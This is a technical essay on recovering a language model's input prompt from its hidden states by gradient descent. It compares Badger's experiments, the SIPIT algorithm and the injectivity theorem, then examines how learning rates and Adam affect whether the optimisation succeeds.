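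### Pena's conjecture

Pena conjectures that input optimisation is overparameterised, meaning that it has many more adjustable numbers than it needs. He claims that the inputs with the lowest loss are close to every starting point, that gradient descent can reach them because there are almost no other local minima, and that they form one vast, connected set.

In high-dimensional space, the distances between random points become similar, not small, so he is mistaken when he supports the first claim by saying that all points become close. For two random vectors whose entries are independent with variance 1, the average distance in two dimensions is about 1.8, and individual distances typically differ from it by about 50%. In 768 dimensions, the average is about 39 and the typical difference is under 3%.

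A set of solutions can be close to every starting point even when individual points are far apart. Suppose the output is the sum of n inputs and has to rise by 1. With one input, that input has to move by 1. With 100 inputs, each can move by 0.01, a Euclidean distance of 0.1, and with 7,680 inputs the distance is about 0.011. The distance shrinks because the added inputs also affect the output. If they didn't, it would still be 1. Pena's short distances therefore support the first claim better than his argument does, although he tested only starting points that resembled token embeddings, not points throughout the space.

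The claim about local minima is plausible. Gradient descent on the squared loss can stop short of the target only where Jᵀr = 0, which requires some combination of the outputs to have zero slope in every input direction. Liu and colleagues argue that such points become rarer as the number of unknowns grows. For m unknowns and n equations, these points typically form a set with m − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space, which is 6,913 fewer for the ten-token GPT-2 prompt.

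But this count is for a typical function, and a trained network may not be typical. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU* (2020) proves that for one kind of small network with somewhat more weights than necessary, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails arbitrarily close to a perfect solution. Gradient descent can also become extremely slow where the gradient is tiny but not zero, as it did in the saturated attention head.

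Pena's runs don't test whether the solutions are connected. Testing that would require looking for a path of near-zero loss between the results of two runs. A large set of solutions can easily be disconnected. For example, if F(x, y) = x² and the target is 1, the solutions are the two parallel lines x = 1 and x = −1. Gradient descent doesn't need the solutions to be connected, because it only has to reach one.

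Convexity of the loss near a solution doesn't explain gradient descent's success either, because even a connected set of solutions usually curves. For F(x, y) = x² + y² and a target of 1, the solutions form a circle. The loss is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.125 halfway between them. Liu and colleagues show that in nonlinear problems with more unknowns than equations, the loss typically isn't convex in any neighbourhood of a solution, however small.

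### Near-linearity or surplus freedom

Near-linearity and surplus freedom, meaning more adjustable numbers than equations, predict different results for experiments that Pena didn't run.

| Experiment | If near-linearity is the reason | If surplus freedom is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the Jacobian at the start and end | It hardly changes | It can change substantially |
| Optimise the tangent approximation instead, then give the result to the real model | The real loss is also near zero | The real loss can stay high |
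| Allow only one token's embedding to change | The loss still reaches the lowest value that the linear map allows | Gradient descent gets stuck more often |
| Match the hidden states at every position | The loss still reaches the lowest value that the linear map allows | Gradient descent gets stuck more often |

The second experiment is the most direct test of near-linearity, and it is the same comparison that Chizat and colleagues use to define lazy training. Both models need the same optimiser and learning rate, or those choices could explain a difference in results.

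The last two experiments remove the surplus of unknowns over equations. Optimising a single token gives d unknowns and d equations, and setting a target at every position gives T·d of each. Neither change makes the model more curved. But optimising only one token can make a target unreachable even for a perfectly linear model, so the target should come from a prompt that differs from the starting prompt only in that token.

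Słowikowski and Majewski's token-by-token recovery on GPT-2 has 768 unknowns for 768 equations at each position. A solution always existed, because the target came from a real token. Their high recovery rates suggest that gradient descent can make useful progress without surplus unknowns, although their search through nearby real tokens could succeed even if the loss didn't reach zero.

Surplus freedom can also be the reason that a model behaves almost linearly during a run. Suppose the output is

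F(x) = sin x₁ + sin x₂ + … + sin xₙ,

all the inputs start at zero, and the target is 0.9. With one input, the tangent suggests moving it to 0.9, but the true output there is only 0.78, which is 13% too low. With 100 inputs, the tangent suggests moving each to 0.009, and the output is then too low by only about 0.001%. The sine function is just as curved in both cases. The approximation is better because each input has a shorter distance to move.

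If this happens in transformers, longer prompts should need less movement per token, and the Jacobian should change less during the run. A nearly constant Jacobian would then be partly a result of having many numbers to adjust, rather than an independent reason for success. Pena's random Llama sequences varied in length, so those runs could test the prediction about movement, but the post doesn't break down the results by length.

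The path provides another test. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) proves that under certain conditions on the Jacobian near the start, gradient descent takes a nearly direct path to approximately the closest solution. This result is also about weights, but we can measure how direct the path is for embeddings by dividing its length by the straight-line distance between its ends. We would expect a ratio close to 1 if the Jacobian hardly changed and the conditioning was good. A much larger ratio would mean that the direction of descent changed along the way, which can happen because the model is curved or, even in a perfectly linear model, because the singular values are very unequal. In the example with singular values of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent corrects one input first and the other much later, so its path is about 1.4 times as long as the straight line.

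## Does reaching the target recover the original words?

In Pena's "bark" run, the model's prediction came to match the one for "neigh", but the token nearest to the optimised embedding was still "bark". We can't expect to identify a prompt from a next-word prediction, since many prompts lead to the same word. A hidden state is a stricter target, but researchers disagree about whether it determines the prompt.

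Benjamin Badger, a machine-learning researcher, tried to recover sentences from the hidden states of GPT-2 small by gradient descent. He mostly failed, and concluded that transformers lose most of the information in their input. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers almost surely lose none of it, and recovered every sentence they tried with the same model.

### Badger's experiments on GPT-2

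In *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, Badger runs GPT-2 on a sentence and records the output. He then starts again from random embeddings at every position and optimises all of them at once. To turn the results into words, he subtracts the position vectors and uses the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix, which gives token u the score

eᵀ(EᵀE)⁻¹eᵤ.

Here e is the optimised vector, eᵤ is the embedding of token u, and the rows of E are the embeddings of all the tokens. The token with the highest score is the answer.

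Badger checked that the embeddings of a real sentence decode to that sentence. But a vector between tokens may not decode to the nearest one. Suppose three tokens have embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), and the optimisation ends at (1, 0.6). The nearest token is (1, 0), but the pseudo-inverse gives the tokens scores of 0.24, −0.16 and 0.25, so the vector decodes to (3, 3), the furthest of the three.

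The first experiment used an untrained GPT-2, cut down to its first layer and the output matrix. For the target "The sky is blue.", a few hundred optimisation steps produced mostly nonsense. More steps produced "Terr sky is blue.", and runs of 1,000 steps or more sometimes recovered the sentence exactly. With two layers, the result was "The sky is tragedies." With all twelve, the result was unrelated words that led to the same next token.

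The trained GPT-2 needed about a hundred times as many steps as the untrained one to get close to the target. Badger set the threshold for "close" by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the true embeddings and measuring how far the output moved. A run succeeded once its output was within that distance of the target. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers made no significant difference. In the one-layer model, removing the output matrix, so that the target was a hidden state instead of logits, cut the number of steps more than a hundredfold.

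Badger suggests that a trained GPT-2 can't pass accurate gradients back to its input. The 64-bit result counts against this, because it makes rounding errors an unlikely cause. Poor conditioning is a better explanation, since even a correct gradient makes slow progress along input directions that barely affect the output. It could also explain why the output matrix matters so much. In a random 50,257 by 768 matrix, the largest singular value is only about 1.3 times the smallest, so an untrained output matrix hardly affects the conditioning. Training can make the singular values much more unequal. Badger didn't measure them, but removing the matrix saved about as many steps as training had added, so the trained matrix probably causes much of the slowdown.

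Faster convergence did not recover the original words. Without the output matrix, the trained first layer gave strings such as "srfAttachPsyNetMessage". In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, 20 steps were more than enough to match the first layer's output, but the resulting words were again unrecognisable.

### Where the gibberish comes from

Some of the failure to recover the words may come from the decoding. In a follow-up essay, *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, Badger restricted the pseudo-inverse to the words of the target sentence. The trained first layer then recovered "The sky is blue." in the right order. Five tokens in five positions have 3,125 possible arrangements if repeats are allowed, so this is unlikely to be luck, and the optimised vectors must have held some information about which word belonged where. With some tuning, the method also worked through four layers, but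 rarely through all twelve.

But decoding can't be the whole explanation. Badger next allowed the words of a slightly longer sentence, "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day." After 20,000 steps the trained layer gave "day or day blue or", while the untrained layer recovered the target in only 200.

Another possible cause is that the search starts far from any real token. Badger starts every coordinate near 0.5, which gives each embedding a length of about 14 at width 768. Token embeddings in the trained GPT-2 small typically have a length of about 4. In an untrained model, their length is only about 0.55, because the standard initialisation draws each coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.02.

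Layer normalisation subtracts the common offset of 0.5, so the attention and feed-forward parts of the first layer respond only to the random remainder, which has a length of about 1.4. The skip connections still carry the offset to the output, where gradient descent can correct it. But if the output barely responds to some part of the starting error, that part stays in the embedding. An error of a tenth of the starting length would be about a third as long as a trained embedding. Słowikowski and Majewski got better results on GPT-2 when they started from zero or a random token than from Gaussian noise.

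The same error would be 2.5 times as long as an untrained embedding, but it would usually do less harm there. Random embeddings are almost perpendicular to one another, so an error rarely resembles a different token. This may be one reason untrained models are easier to invert. It isn't the only one, because Badger still got gibberish after putting an untrained embedding matrix in front of a trained layer.

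In one run, Badger started from a mix of 99.9% of the true embeddings and 0.1% noise. If the noise had its usual distribution, each vector was only about 0.015 from the correct one. Noise about a hundred times larger typically leaves the decoded words unchanged, so the starting point would already have decoded to "This is a prompt sentence." After 1,000 steps, the output was very close to the target, but only "a" and the full stop were still right. Gradient descent had moved from the right answer to a wrong one with nearly the same output, probably because the steps were too large. A lack of information in the output can't explain why the run left the right words.

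### Masked mixers

Badger blames attention for the failures. Attention concentrates on some tokens at the expense of others, and he argues that the neglected tokens can then change without affecting the output. To test this, he built a model without attention, which he describes in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*. A masked mixer combines the vectors at different positions with fixed weights:

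oᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ wᵢⱼxⱼ

In a transformer, the weights wᵢⱼ depend on the queries and keys. A masked mixer instead learns them in training and uses the same weights for every text, so it has no attention softmax that could saturate, although its feed-forward layers are nonlinear.

Badger measured recovery with a normalised Hamming distance, the fraction of non-padding tokens that the procedure gets wrong. He ran 500 steps of joint optimisation on eight-layer models, with the last layer's hidden states as the target and texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Untrained mixers recovered the text almost perfectly, and the larger ones still did after training. Transformers recovered little or nothing, although training improved their recovery somewhat, whereas it had worsened GPT-2's in his earlier experiments. With ten times as much training data, the gap between mixers and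 transformers became much smaller.

The comparison gives the mixers an advantage. In at least one test the mixer was twice as wide as the transformer (512 numbers versus 256), and Badger's other experiments suggest that wider models are easier to invert. The transformers also had 32 attention heads, which he later found to be far too many for this dataset.

Badger reports that mixers are also better at retrieval. When matching a query to the right mathematical text in samples of 8,192, the mixer was right 70.6% of the time and the transformer 50.4%. He had predicted this from the loss of information. But the result shows only that the mixer's hidden states are easier to use for matching. A transformer's states could contain the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

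The argument about neglected tokens is also too strong, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. A token with a weight of 0.000045, as in the saturated head described earlier, is hard to recover through that head but isn't erased, since a change of length 1 in its value still moves the head's output by 0.000045.

In *Information between tokens*, Badger repeated the experiments with larger models. He correctly recovered "The sky is blue", apart from the full stop, from the output of Llama 7B's first layer. When he removed the skip connection around attention in a trained Llama, he couldn't recover any tokens. Recovery therefore depended on the skip connection, which carries each embedding directly to the output at its own position.

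Badger then left the first position out of the loss, so the first word could be recovered only from its effect on later positions. Recovery failed in trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, and he concluded that attention passes too little information between positions to identify a word.

### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 over the random initial weights, a decoder-only transformer is injective on prompts, meaning that any two different prompts give different final hidden states at their last positions.

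For example, if a model has two tokens with one-number embeddings θ₁ and θ₂, and its hidden state is just the embedding, the two single-token prompts produce the same hidden state only when θ₁ = θ₂. These weights form a line in the plane of all possible weights. A line has no area, so random weights have zero probability of landing on it.

For a real transformer with weights θ and two different prompts s and s′, let r be the final hidden state at the last position. The proof considers

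h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. This function is analytic in the weights. As in the proof that GPT-2 has no exactly linear regions, it must therefore be zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume.

One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the layers separates them, because the hidden state is then only the embedding plus the position vector. If they differ earlier, setting one attention head to copy information about the first differing token to the last position separates them. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the weights that make some pair of them collide still form a set with no volume.

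The proof shows that a gradient step can't move a region of weights that has volume onto that set, which has none, because the determinant of the step's Jacobian is zero only on a set with no volume. Other kinds of update could. In the two-token model, replacing both embeddings with their average would move the whole plane onto the line θ₁ = θ₂.

The theorem assumes analytic activation functions, which include GELU but not ReLU. It also assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and that training takes finitely many gradient descent steps, on the full data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Most language models are trained with variants such as Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the result to other smooth training procedures under a condition on the optimiser. Someone can still build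 in collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem guarantees that two hidden states differ, but not by how much. A difference of 10⁻³⁰ would satisfy the theorem but be useless in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, about 5 billion pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model.

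They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, which gives about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. Again there were no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the closest pairs were typically pieces of code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end.

### SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues use injectivity in a recovery algorithm called SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates), which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position after some layer. The hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can recover the text from left to right.

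1. Keep the tokens recovered so far, and place a continuous vector e at the next position.
2. Run the model, and compute the gradient of half the squared distance between the hidden state at that position and the target.
3. Move e one step against the gradient.
4. Rank the tokens not yet tried by the distance between their embeddings and e.
5. Put the closest one in place of e, and run the model on it. Accept the token if its hidden state matches the target within a small tolerance.
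6. If it doesn't match, cross it off and go back to step 2. If it does, go on to the next position.

In practice SIPIT also limits the length of the gradient, and after every 50 candidates it moves e to the embedding of the nearest untried token.

The guarantee comes from steps 5 and 6. The gradient only affects the order in which SIPIT tests tokens. If no token matches earlier, SIPIT eventually tries the whole vocabulary, and injectivity ensures that exactly one token fits. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million tests.

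The original token can still be identified if the target contains a small error. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens at that position. If the target is within ε of the correct hidden state and ε is less than Δ/2, only the correct token's state is within ε of the target. If two tokens' states were both that close, they would be at most 2ε apart, which is less than Δ and contradicts its definition.

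The researchers tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 small. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random tokens.

| Method | Mean time per prompt | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT with gradient ranking | 28 seconds | 100% |
| SIPIT with random order | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| Hard Prompts | 6,133 seconds | 0% |

Trying candidates in random order also recovers every prompt, so the 100% recovery rate isn't evidence that gradient descent can invert GPT-2. The gradient makes the search about 140 times faster. In a separate comparison by Słowikowski and Majewski, the released SIPIT code also recovered all 100 prompts.

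Hard Prompts, a 2023 method by Wen and colleagues, optimises a continuous vector for each token. At every step it replaces these vectors with their nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the continuous vectors. It was designed to find any prompt that works well, for example with a model that compares images and text. Nikolaou and colleagues adapted it to match hidden states and ran it for about 250,000 steps per prompt, but it recovered nothing. This result doesn't show how well a gradient method designed for recovery would do, because Hard Prompts was built for a different task and doesn't test tokens one by one at each position.

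SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. On average it tried 0.19% of Mistral's vocabulary and 0.21% of Llama's, or about 60 and 270 tokens. Testing tokens in random order would cover about half the vocabulary on average. SIPIT takes one gradient step before each test, so it also averaged about 60 and 270 steps. Many of the wrong candidates may be tokens that the vector passes on its way to the right one.

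In GPT-2, random sequences were faster to recover than real text. Prompts of 100 tokens took 107 seconds on average when the tokens were random, 129 seconds when they came from Wikipedia and 146 seconds when they came from GPT-2's training data. Times varied a lot within each group. The researchers suggest that hidden states of real sentences lie closer together, which makes the loss flatter.

### Different words, nearly identical states

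SIPIT's results show that the hidden states of a trained GPT-2 contain enough information to identify the words, at least when we have the state at every position. Badger's results show that gradient descent over arbitrary vectors often fails to find those words. Both can be true of the same model. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.001x₂)

and a vocabulary of three tokens, A = (1, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (1.4, 9). Their outputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1.4, 0.009), so F is injective on the vocabulary. Suppose the target is the output of A and gradient descent starts at (0, 9). It soon moves x₁ to 1 but hardly changes x₂, because the output barely responds to it. The loss at (1, 9) is only 0.00004, yet the nearest token is C. If we instead run F on each token, A matches exactly, while B and C miss by 1 and 0.4.

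GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Because there are finitely many, the model can map each one to a different point in a 768-dimensional space. But gradient descent searches all the vectors in a 7,680-dimensional space, and no continuous function can map that space into 768 dimensions without giving some inputs the same output.

Badger says he means invertibility only for realistic inputs, but his procedure searches arbitrary vectors and looks for the nearest words only at the end. When it fails to recover the original words, we can't tell whether the model lost information about them or the search ended at a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

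### One position at a time

Badger optimises all positions together, while SIPIT recovers them one by one. If the target is a single hidden state, joint optimisation has more unknowns than equations, so many inputs usually match the target. With a target at every position, both approaches have as many equations as unknowns.

Even then, joint optimisation can be much harder. Suppose two positions hold one number each, with hidden states

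h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 3x₁ + x₂.

The singular values of the joint Jacobian are about 3.30 and 0.30. With the best fixed step size, the slowest part of the error shrinks by 1.7% per step, so removing 99% of it takes about 270 steps. If we solve for x₁ first and then hold it fixed, each equation has a slope of 1, and one step of size 1 solves it exactly.

In a transformer, errors at early positions also change the attention weights at later ones. While the early embeddings are wrong, gradient descent may move the later ones to compensate. SIPIT avoids this because it accepts only tokens that match and never has to revise them.

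Badger also tried to recover words one at a time in *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*. He got gibberish even from an untrained model, and concluded that the sequential nature of language did not cause the failures. But in his published code, the call that optimises each vector doesn't include the words recovered so far. If the search ran without them, even the correct word wouldn't generally have matched the target, because a hidden state also depends on the preceding words.

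### Information from earlier words

SIPIT always uses the hidden state at a token's own position, so its success doesn't answer Badger's claim that too little information passes between positions. In another experiment, more relevant to that claim, Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia before the same instruction, which ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The last token and its position were always the same, so any difference in its hidden state had to come through attention.

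The two closest states were 0.012 apart after the first layer of Mistral 7B and 3.5 apart after the last. The next word was "dog" in every case. Information about the earlier text therefore reaches the last position even when it doesn't change the predicted word.

The small distance after the first layer may help explain Badger's failures, since most of his Llama tests used that layer. His task was also harder in one respect, because he had to identify a single word, while these prompts differed in whole passages.

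Leaving the first position out of the loss also leaves more unknowns than constraints, so some changes to the embeddings don't affect the loss to first order. This can't be the only reason Badger's procedure failed, because some trained mixers recovered the missing word under the same conditions. Mixing positions with fixed weights seems to make earlier words easier to recover by gradient descent.

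The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT can't recover the prompt from it because SIPIT checks one token at a time, using the hidden state at each position. Testing every 20-token prompt instead would take about 10⁹⁴ runs of GPT-2. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

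## How does the learning rate decide whether the optimisation succeeds?

SIPIT tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate because it tests a real token after every step. An optimisation that checks tokens only at the end, or never, is much more sensitive to the learning rate. For a linear model, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 2/σ₁². A transformer has no single σ₁ because its Jacobian changes with the input, so a learning rate that works at one point in a run can fail at another.

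### Curvature and the largest safe step

The gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr, and both J and r depend on the input. Differentiating again with the product rule gives the curvature of the loss:

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the model's i-th output, and ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the largest eigenvalue of the sum is λ, the step size should be below 2/λ near that input. In a linear model the second term is zero and λ is σ₁², so the limit is 2/σ₁², as before.

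In the two-number example at (2, 1), the residual is (1, −1) and the two terms are

```
JᵀJ = | 17   6 |     Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ = |  2  −1 |
      |  6   5 |                | −1   0 |
```

The first term alone would limit the step size to 0.103, but the sum lowers this limit to 0.097. If the target were ten times as far away in the same direction, the residual would be (10, −10) and the limit would be 0.053.

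The second term therefore matters most early in a run, when the residual is large, and disappears if the run reaches its target. In Liu and colleagues' step limit, 1/(C² + β‖r₀‖), C² bounds the first term and β‖r₀‖ bounds the second at the start of the run.

The first term also changes during a run. The limit is 0.136 at the solution near (1.30, 2.30), so a step size of 0.12 is too large at the start of this run but acceptable at the end. The change can be far greater in a saturated attention head. In the head with two keys and a target output of 0.5, the limit is 32 at the target, but at a gap of 10 the slope is so small that 2/σ² is nearly a billion. Measuring the Jacobian only at the start is therefore not enough to choose a step size for the whole run.

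### Steps that are too large or too small

A step that is too large can move the input to a point where the gradient is too small to help. Suppose the same head starts at a gap of 2, where its output is 0.88 and the gradient is useful. A step size of 20 reduces the gap to 1.2. A step size of 300 takes it to −10, where the head is saturated on the other token. The loss is then higher than at the start, and the gradient is about 1,800 times smaller, so the next step moves the gap back by only 0.007.

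If the steps are too small, the run ends before it corrects the weak directions. After N steps of size η, the error along an output direction with singular value σ is multiplied by about exp(−ησ²N). With η = 1/σ₁², half the limit, reducing that error to about a third takes (σ₁/σ)² steps. A run of 1,000 steps therefore corrects directions whose singular values are at least about 1/32 of the largest, and leaves most of the error in weaker ones. Fernando and Guitchounts measured ratios of 100 to 1,000 between the largest and smallest singular values in Llama's middle layers. At those ratios, the weakest direction would need between 10,000 and a million steps for the same reduction.

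A poorly conditioned model is hard to tune because no single learning rate suits both its strongest and weakest directions. The strongest direction limits how large each step can be, and at that step size the weakest direction needs many steps to converge. In *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, Badger calls the trained GPT-2 "very poorly conditioned" and reports that it needed careful tuning of the learning rate η.

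### How far Adam moves an embedding

Adam largely removes the link between the size of the gradient and the size of the step. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, separately for each coordinate:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t to correct for this. It then moves the coordinate by −η·m̂/√v̂, where m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages. (The 0.9 and 0.999 are the usual settings, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

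At the first step m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so the coordinate moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss, whether g is 100 or 0.001. If an embedding has d coordinates and all of them have a gradient, it moves a total distance of

η√d.

For GPT-2 small with η = 0.05, this is 0.05 × √768, or about 1.39.

Adam helps when an attention head is saturated. If it adjusts the gap between attention scores directly with η = 0.05, it moves the gap by about 0.05 or more per step, however small the gradient is. Reducing the gap from 10 to 2 therefore takes fewer than 160 steps, compared with about 44,000 for plain gradient descent.

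Adam also helps with poor conditioning if the weak directions line up with individual coordinates. In the example with singular values of 10 and 0.1, Adam moves both inputs at the same speed. If every coordinate mixes strong and weak directions, Adam helps much less, because dividing each coordinate's gradient by its own average size can't separate them.

The first step of 1.39 is large, about a third of the typical length of a GPT-2 token embedding, which is about 4. Two perpendicular vectors of length 4 are 5.7 apart, but pairs of GPT-2 embeddings are usually closer because they share a large common component. If two embeddings were 2.8 apart, a step of 1.39 from one straight towards the other would reach the halfway point.

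However, how much the output changes depends on the direction of the step as well as its length. Badger added random noise of almost exactly this length to every embedding of a sentence, which typically left GPT-2's decoded output unchanged. Adam's first step has the same length but follows the signs of the gradient, so it should usually affect the loss much more than random noise does.

The same learning rate, η = 0.05, has a different effect in other models. In an untrained GPT-2, where embeddings have a length of about 0.55, the first step would be 2.5 times as long as the embedding. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, according to *Mapping the semantic void*, so its first step would be 3.2 long. Normalisation also matters because it makes a model less sensitive to a given change when the vector is longer. Optimising ten GPT-2 tokens at once instead of one raises the total length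 of the first step from 1.39 to 4.4.

### Learning rates tested on GPT-2

Słowikowski and Majewski tested these choices in the most detail, recovering ten-token prompts from GPT-2 one token at a time. At each position, they optimised an embedding until the loss fell below 0.0001 or the step budget ran out. They then ran the model on each of the C tokens nearest to that embedding in turn and accepted the first whose hidden state matched the target. If none matched, they took the nearest token and moved to the next position.

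A starting learning rate of 0.05 gave the best balance of speed and stability among those tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. Larger rates reduced the loss faster at first but then overshot the narrow area around the correct embedding. In GPT-2, the first step is about 7% of a typical embedding's length at a rate of 0.01, 35% at 0.05, and 350% at 0.5. The paper doesn't give recovery rates for each learning rate, so we can't tell how much worse 0.02 or 0.1 would have been.

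Plain Adam was unstable, with an early spike in the loss that could throw the run off course. Two changes removed the spike and raised the share of prompts recovered. One was cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero along half a cosine wave:

ηₖ = ½η₀(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where k is the current step and K the budget. The other was gradient clipping, which rescales any gradient longer than 1 to a length of exactly 1.

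Słowikowski and Majewski tested clipping and cosine decay only together, but clipping is more likely to prevent an early spike, because cosine decay barely lowers the learning rate at the start. After 100 of 1,000 steps, the learning rate is still at 98% of its initial value.

Clipping matters only from Adam's second step on. It doesn't shorten the first step, because rescaling the gradient changes m̂ and √v̂ by the same factor. Suppose a coordinate has a gradient of 100, and the first step takes it just past the minimum, where the gradient is −1. Without clipping, the first gradient dominates both averages, and Adam moves another 0.66η away from the minimum. If we clip the first gradient to 1, Adam moves back by 0.05η instead.

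Learning rate decay probably helps more at the end of the optimisation, when steps of a fixed size can keep jumping back and forth across the solution and smaller ones can settle closer to it. This jumping is a particular problem with Badger's loss, the sum of absolute differences, because its gradient doesn't shrink as the output approaches the target. Badger found linear decay to η/10 fastest.

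Starting from zeros worked about as well as starting from the embedding of a random token. Adam's first steps are large enough that about three would cover the distance from zero to a typical token embedding. Nearly all of the optimisation steps therefore go towards finding the right direction and converging precisely.

### More steps or more candidates

The paper's abstract attributes the rise in exact recovery from 66.9% to 97.5% to a longer candidate list, but the number of steps also doubled. A separate test varied the number of steps while keeping the list at 2,000 tokens, so we can roughly estimate how much each change contributed.

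| Steps | Candidates | Prompts recovered exactly | Failure rate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,000 | about 14% | 18% |
| 600 | 100 | 35% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 84% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 0.25% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. A prompt counts as recovered only if all ten tokens are right, so a recovery rate of 66.9% means that each token had, on average, a 96.1% chance (0.669^0.1) of being right if the earlier ones were.

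Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps cut the failure rate by more than half, and the longer list then cut it to about a seventh. The list had the larger effect, but the comparison is approximate because the sample sizes differ. The 84% apparently comes from 50 prompts, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

A long candidate list can't make up for too few steps. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered fewer prompts with 250 steps and 2,000 candidates than with 600 steps and 100 candidates. A long list also isn't enough without useful information from the optimisation. Even 10,000 tokens are only a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so randomly chosen lists of that size would include the correct token at all ten positions for about one prompt in ten million.

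The step budget also affects the learning rate in this experiment, because the cosine schedule always reaches zero at the end of the budget. The learning rate therefore falls eight times as fast in a run of 250 steps as in a run of 2,000. Part of the poor result at 250 steps may come from the learning rate decaying too early.

Słowikowski and Majewski also tracked how close the correct token was to the optimised embedding during the run with 2,000 steps. The correct token typically became one of the nearest before step 300 if they recovered it, and typically never did if they got it wrong. They conclude that only a wider list, not more steps, helps with the tokens they got wrong. This conclusion holds only for tokens that were still wrong after 2,000 steps, because the comparison leaves out those that the extra steps had already corrected.

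Very common tokens such as "the", "of", "and" and the comma were the most frequent failures, while names, technical terms and digits were rarely wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that common words have embeddings close to many others, so a tiny error can make a neighbour the nearest token. If so, a small final step should help most with these tokens.

The counts overstate the pattern, though. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, but so do most tokens in ordinary English text, and common words have more chances to fail. The paper doesn't give failure rates per occurrence. About 149 of the 450 prompts failed, with an average of 3.6 wrong tokens each, and because errors spread to later positions, many were probably caused by an earlier one.

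SIPIT was much faster on the same 100 prompts.

| Method | Seconds per token | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, 2,000 candidates | 17.8 | 73% |
| 2,000 steps, 10,000 candidates | 30.6 | 96% |
| SIPIT | 0.65 | 100% |

SIPIT's vector doesn't have to converge, as long as it makes the right token the next one to be tested at some point. For recovering words, testing tokens more often seems to help more than a better learning rate. Soft prompting has no token to test, because its goal is a continuous vector.

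### Learning rates for soft prompts

Unlike the recovery experiments, soft-prompt tuning usually averages the loss over many training examples and tests the result on new ones. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* used a constant learning rate of 0.3, six times the best rate for GPT-2. It trained prompts for T5 models for 30,000 steps with Adafactor, an optimiser related to Adam. The researchers chose the constant rate after searching between 0.001 and 0.5 and trying learning-rate decay.

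They also tried Adafactor's parameter scaling, which multiplies each update by the size of the vector it changes, but left it off. This is weak evidence that steps don't have to scale with embedding length, because the search was manual and a well-chosen absolute rate can have the same effect within one family of models.

In *Residual Prompt Tuning*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested T5-Large with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03, 0.3 and 10. The best rate for ordinary soft prompts depended on the task. A reading-comprehension task did best at low rates, a small textual-inference dataset did best at high ones, and a task on word meanings peaked at one particular rate. When they passed the soft prompt through a small trainable network with a skip connection, the average score varied by less than two points between rates of 0.01 and 10. How we parameterise the embeddings can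 therefore matter as much as the learning rate.

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still describes prompt tuning as hard to converge and dependent on the starting point and learning rate. The number of steps needed also varies widely between models. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026), soft prompts for school mathematics problems reached full accuracy on the training problems after 118 iterations with Gemma-2B-IT and after 7 with Qwen1.5-14B.

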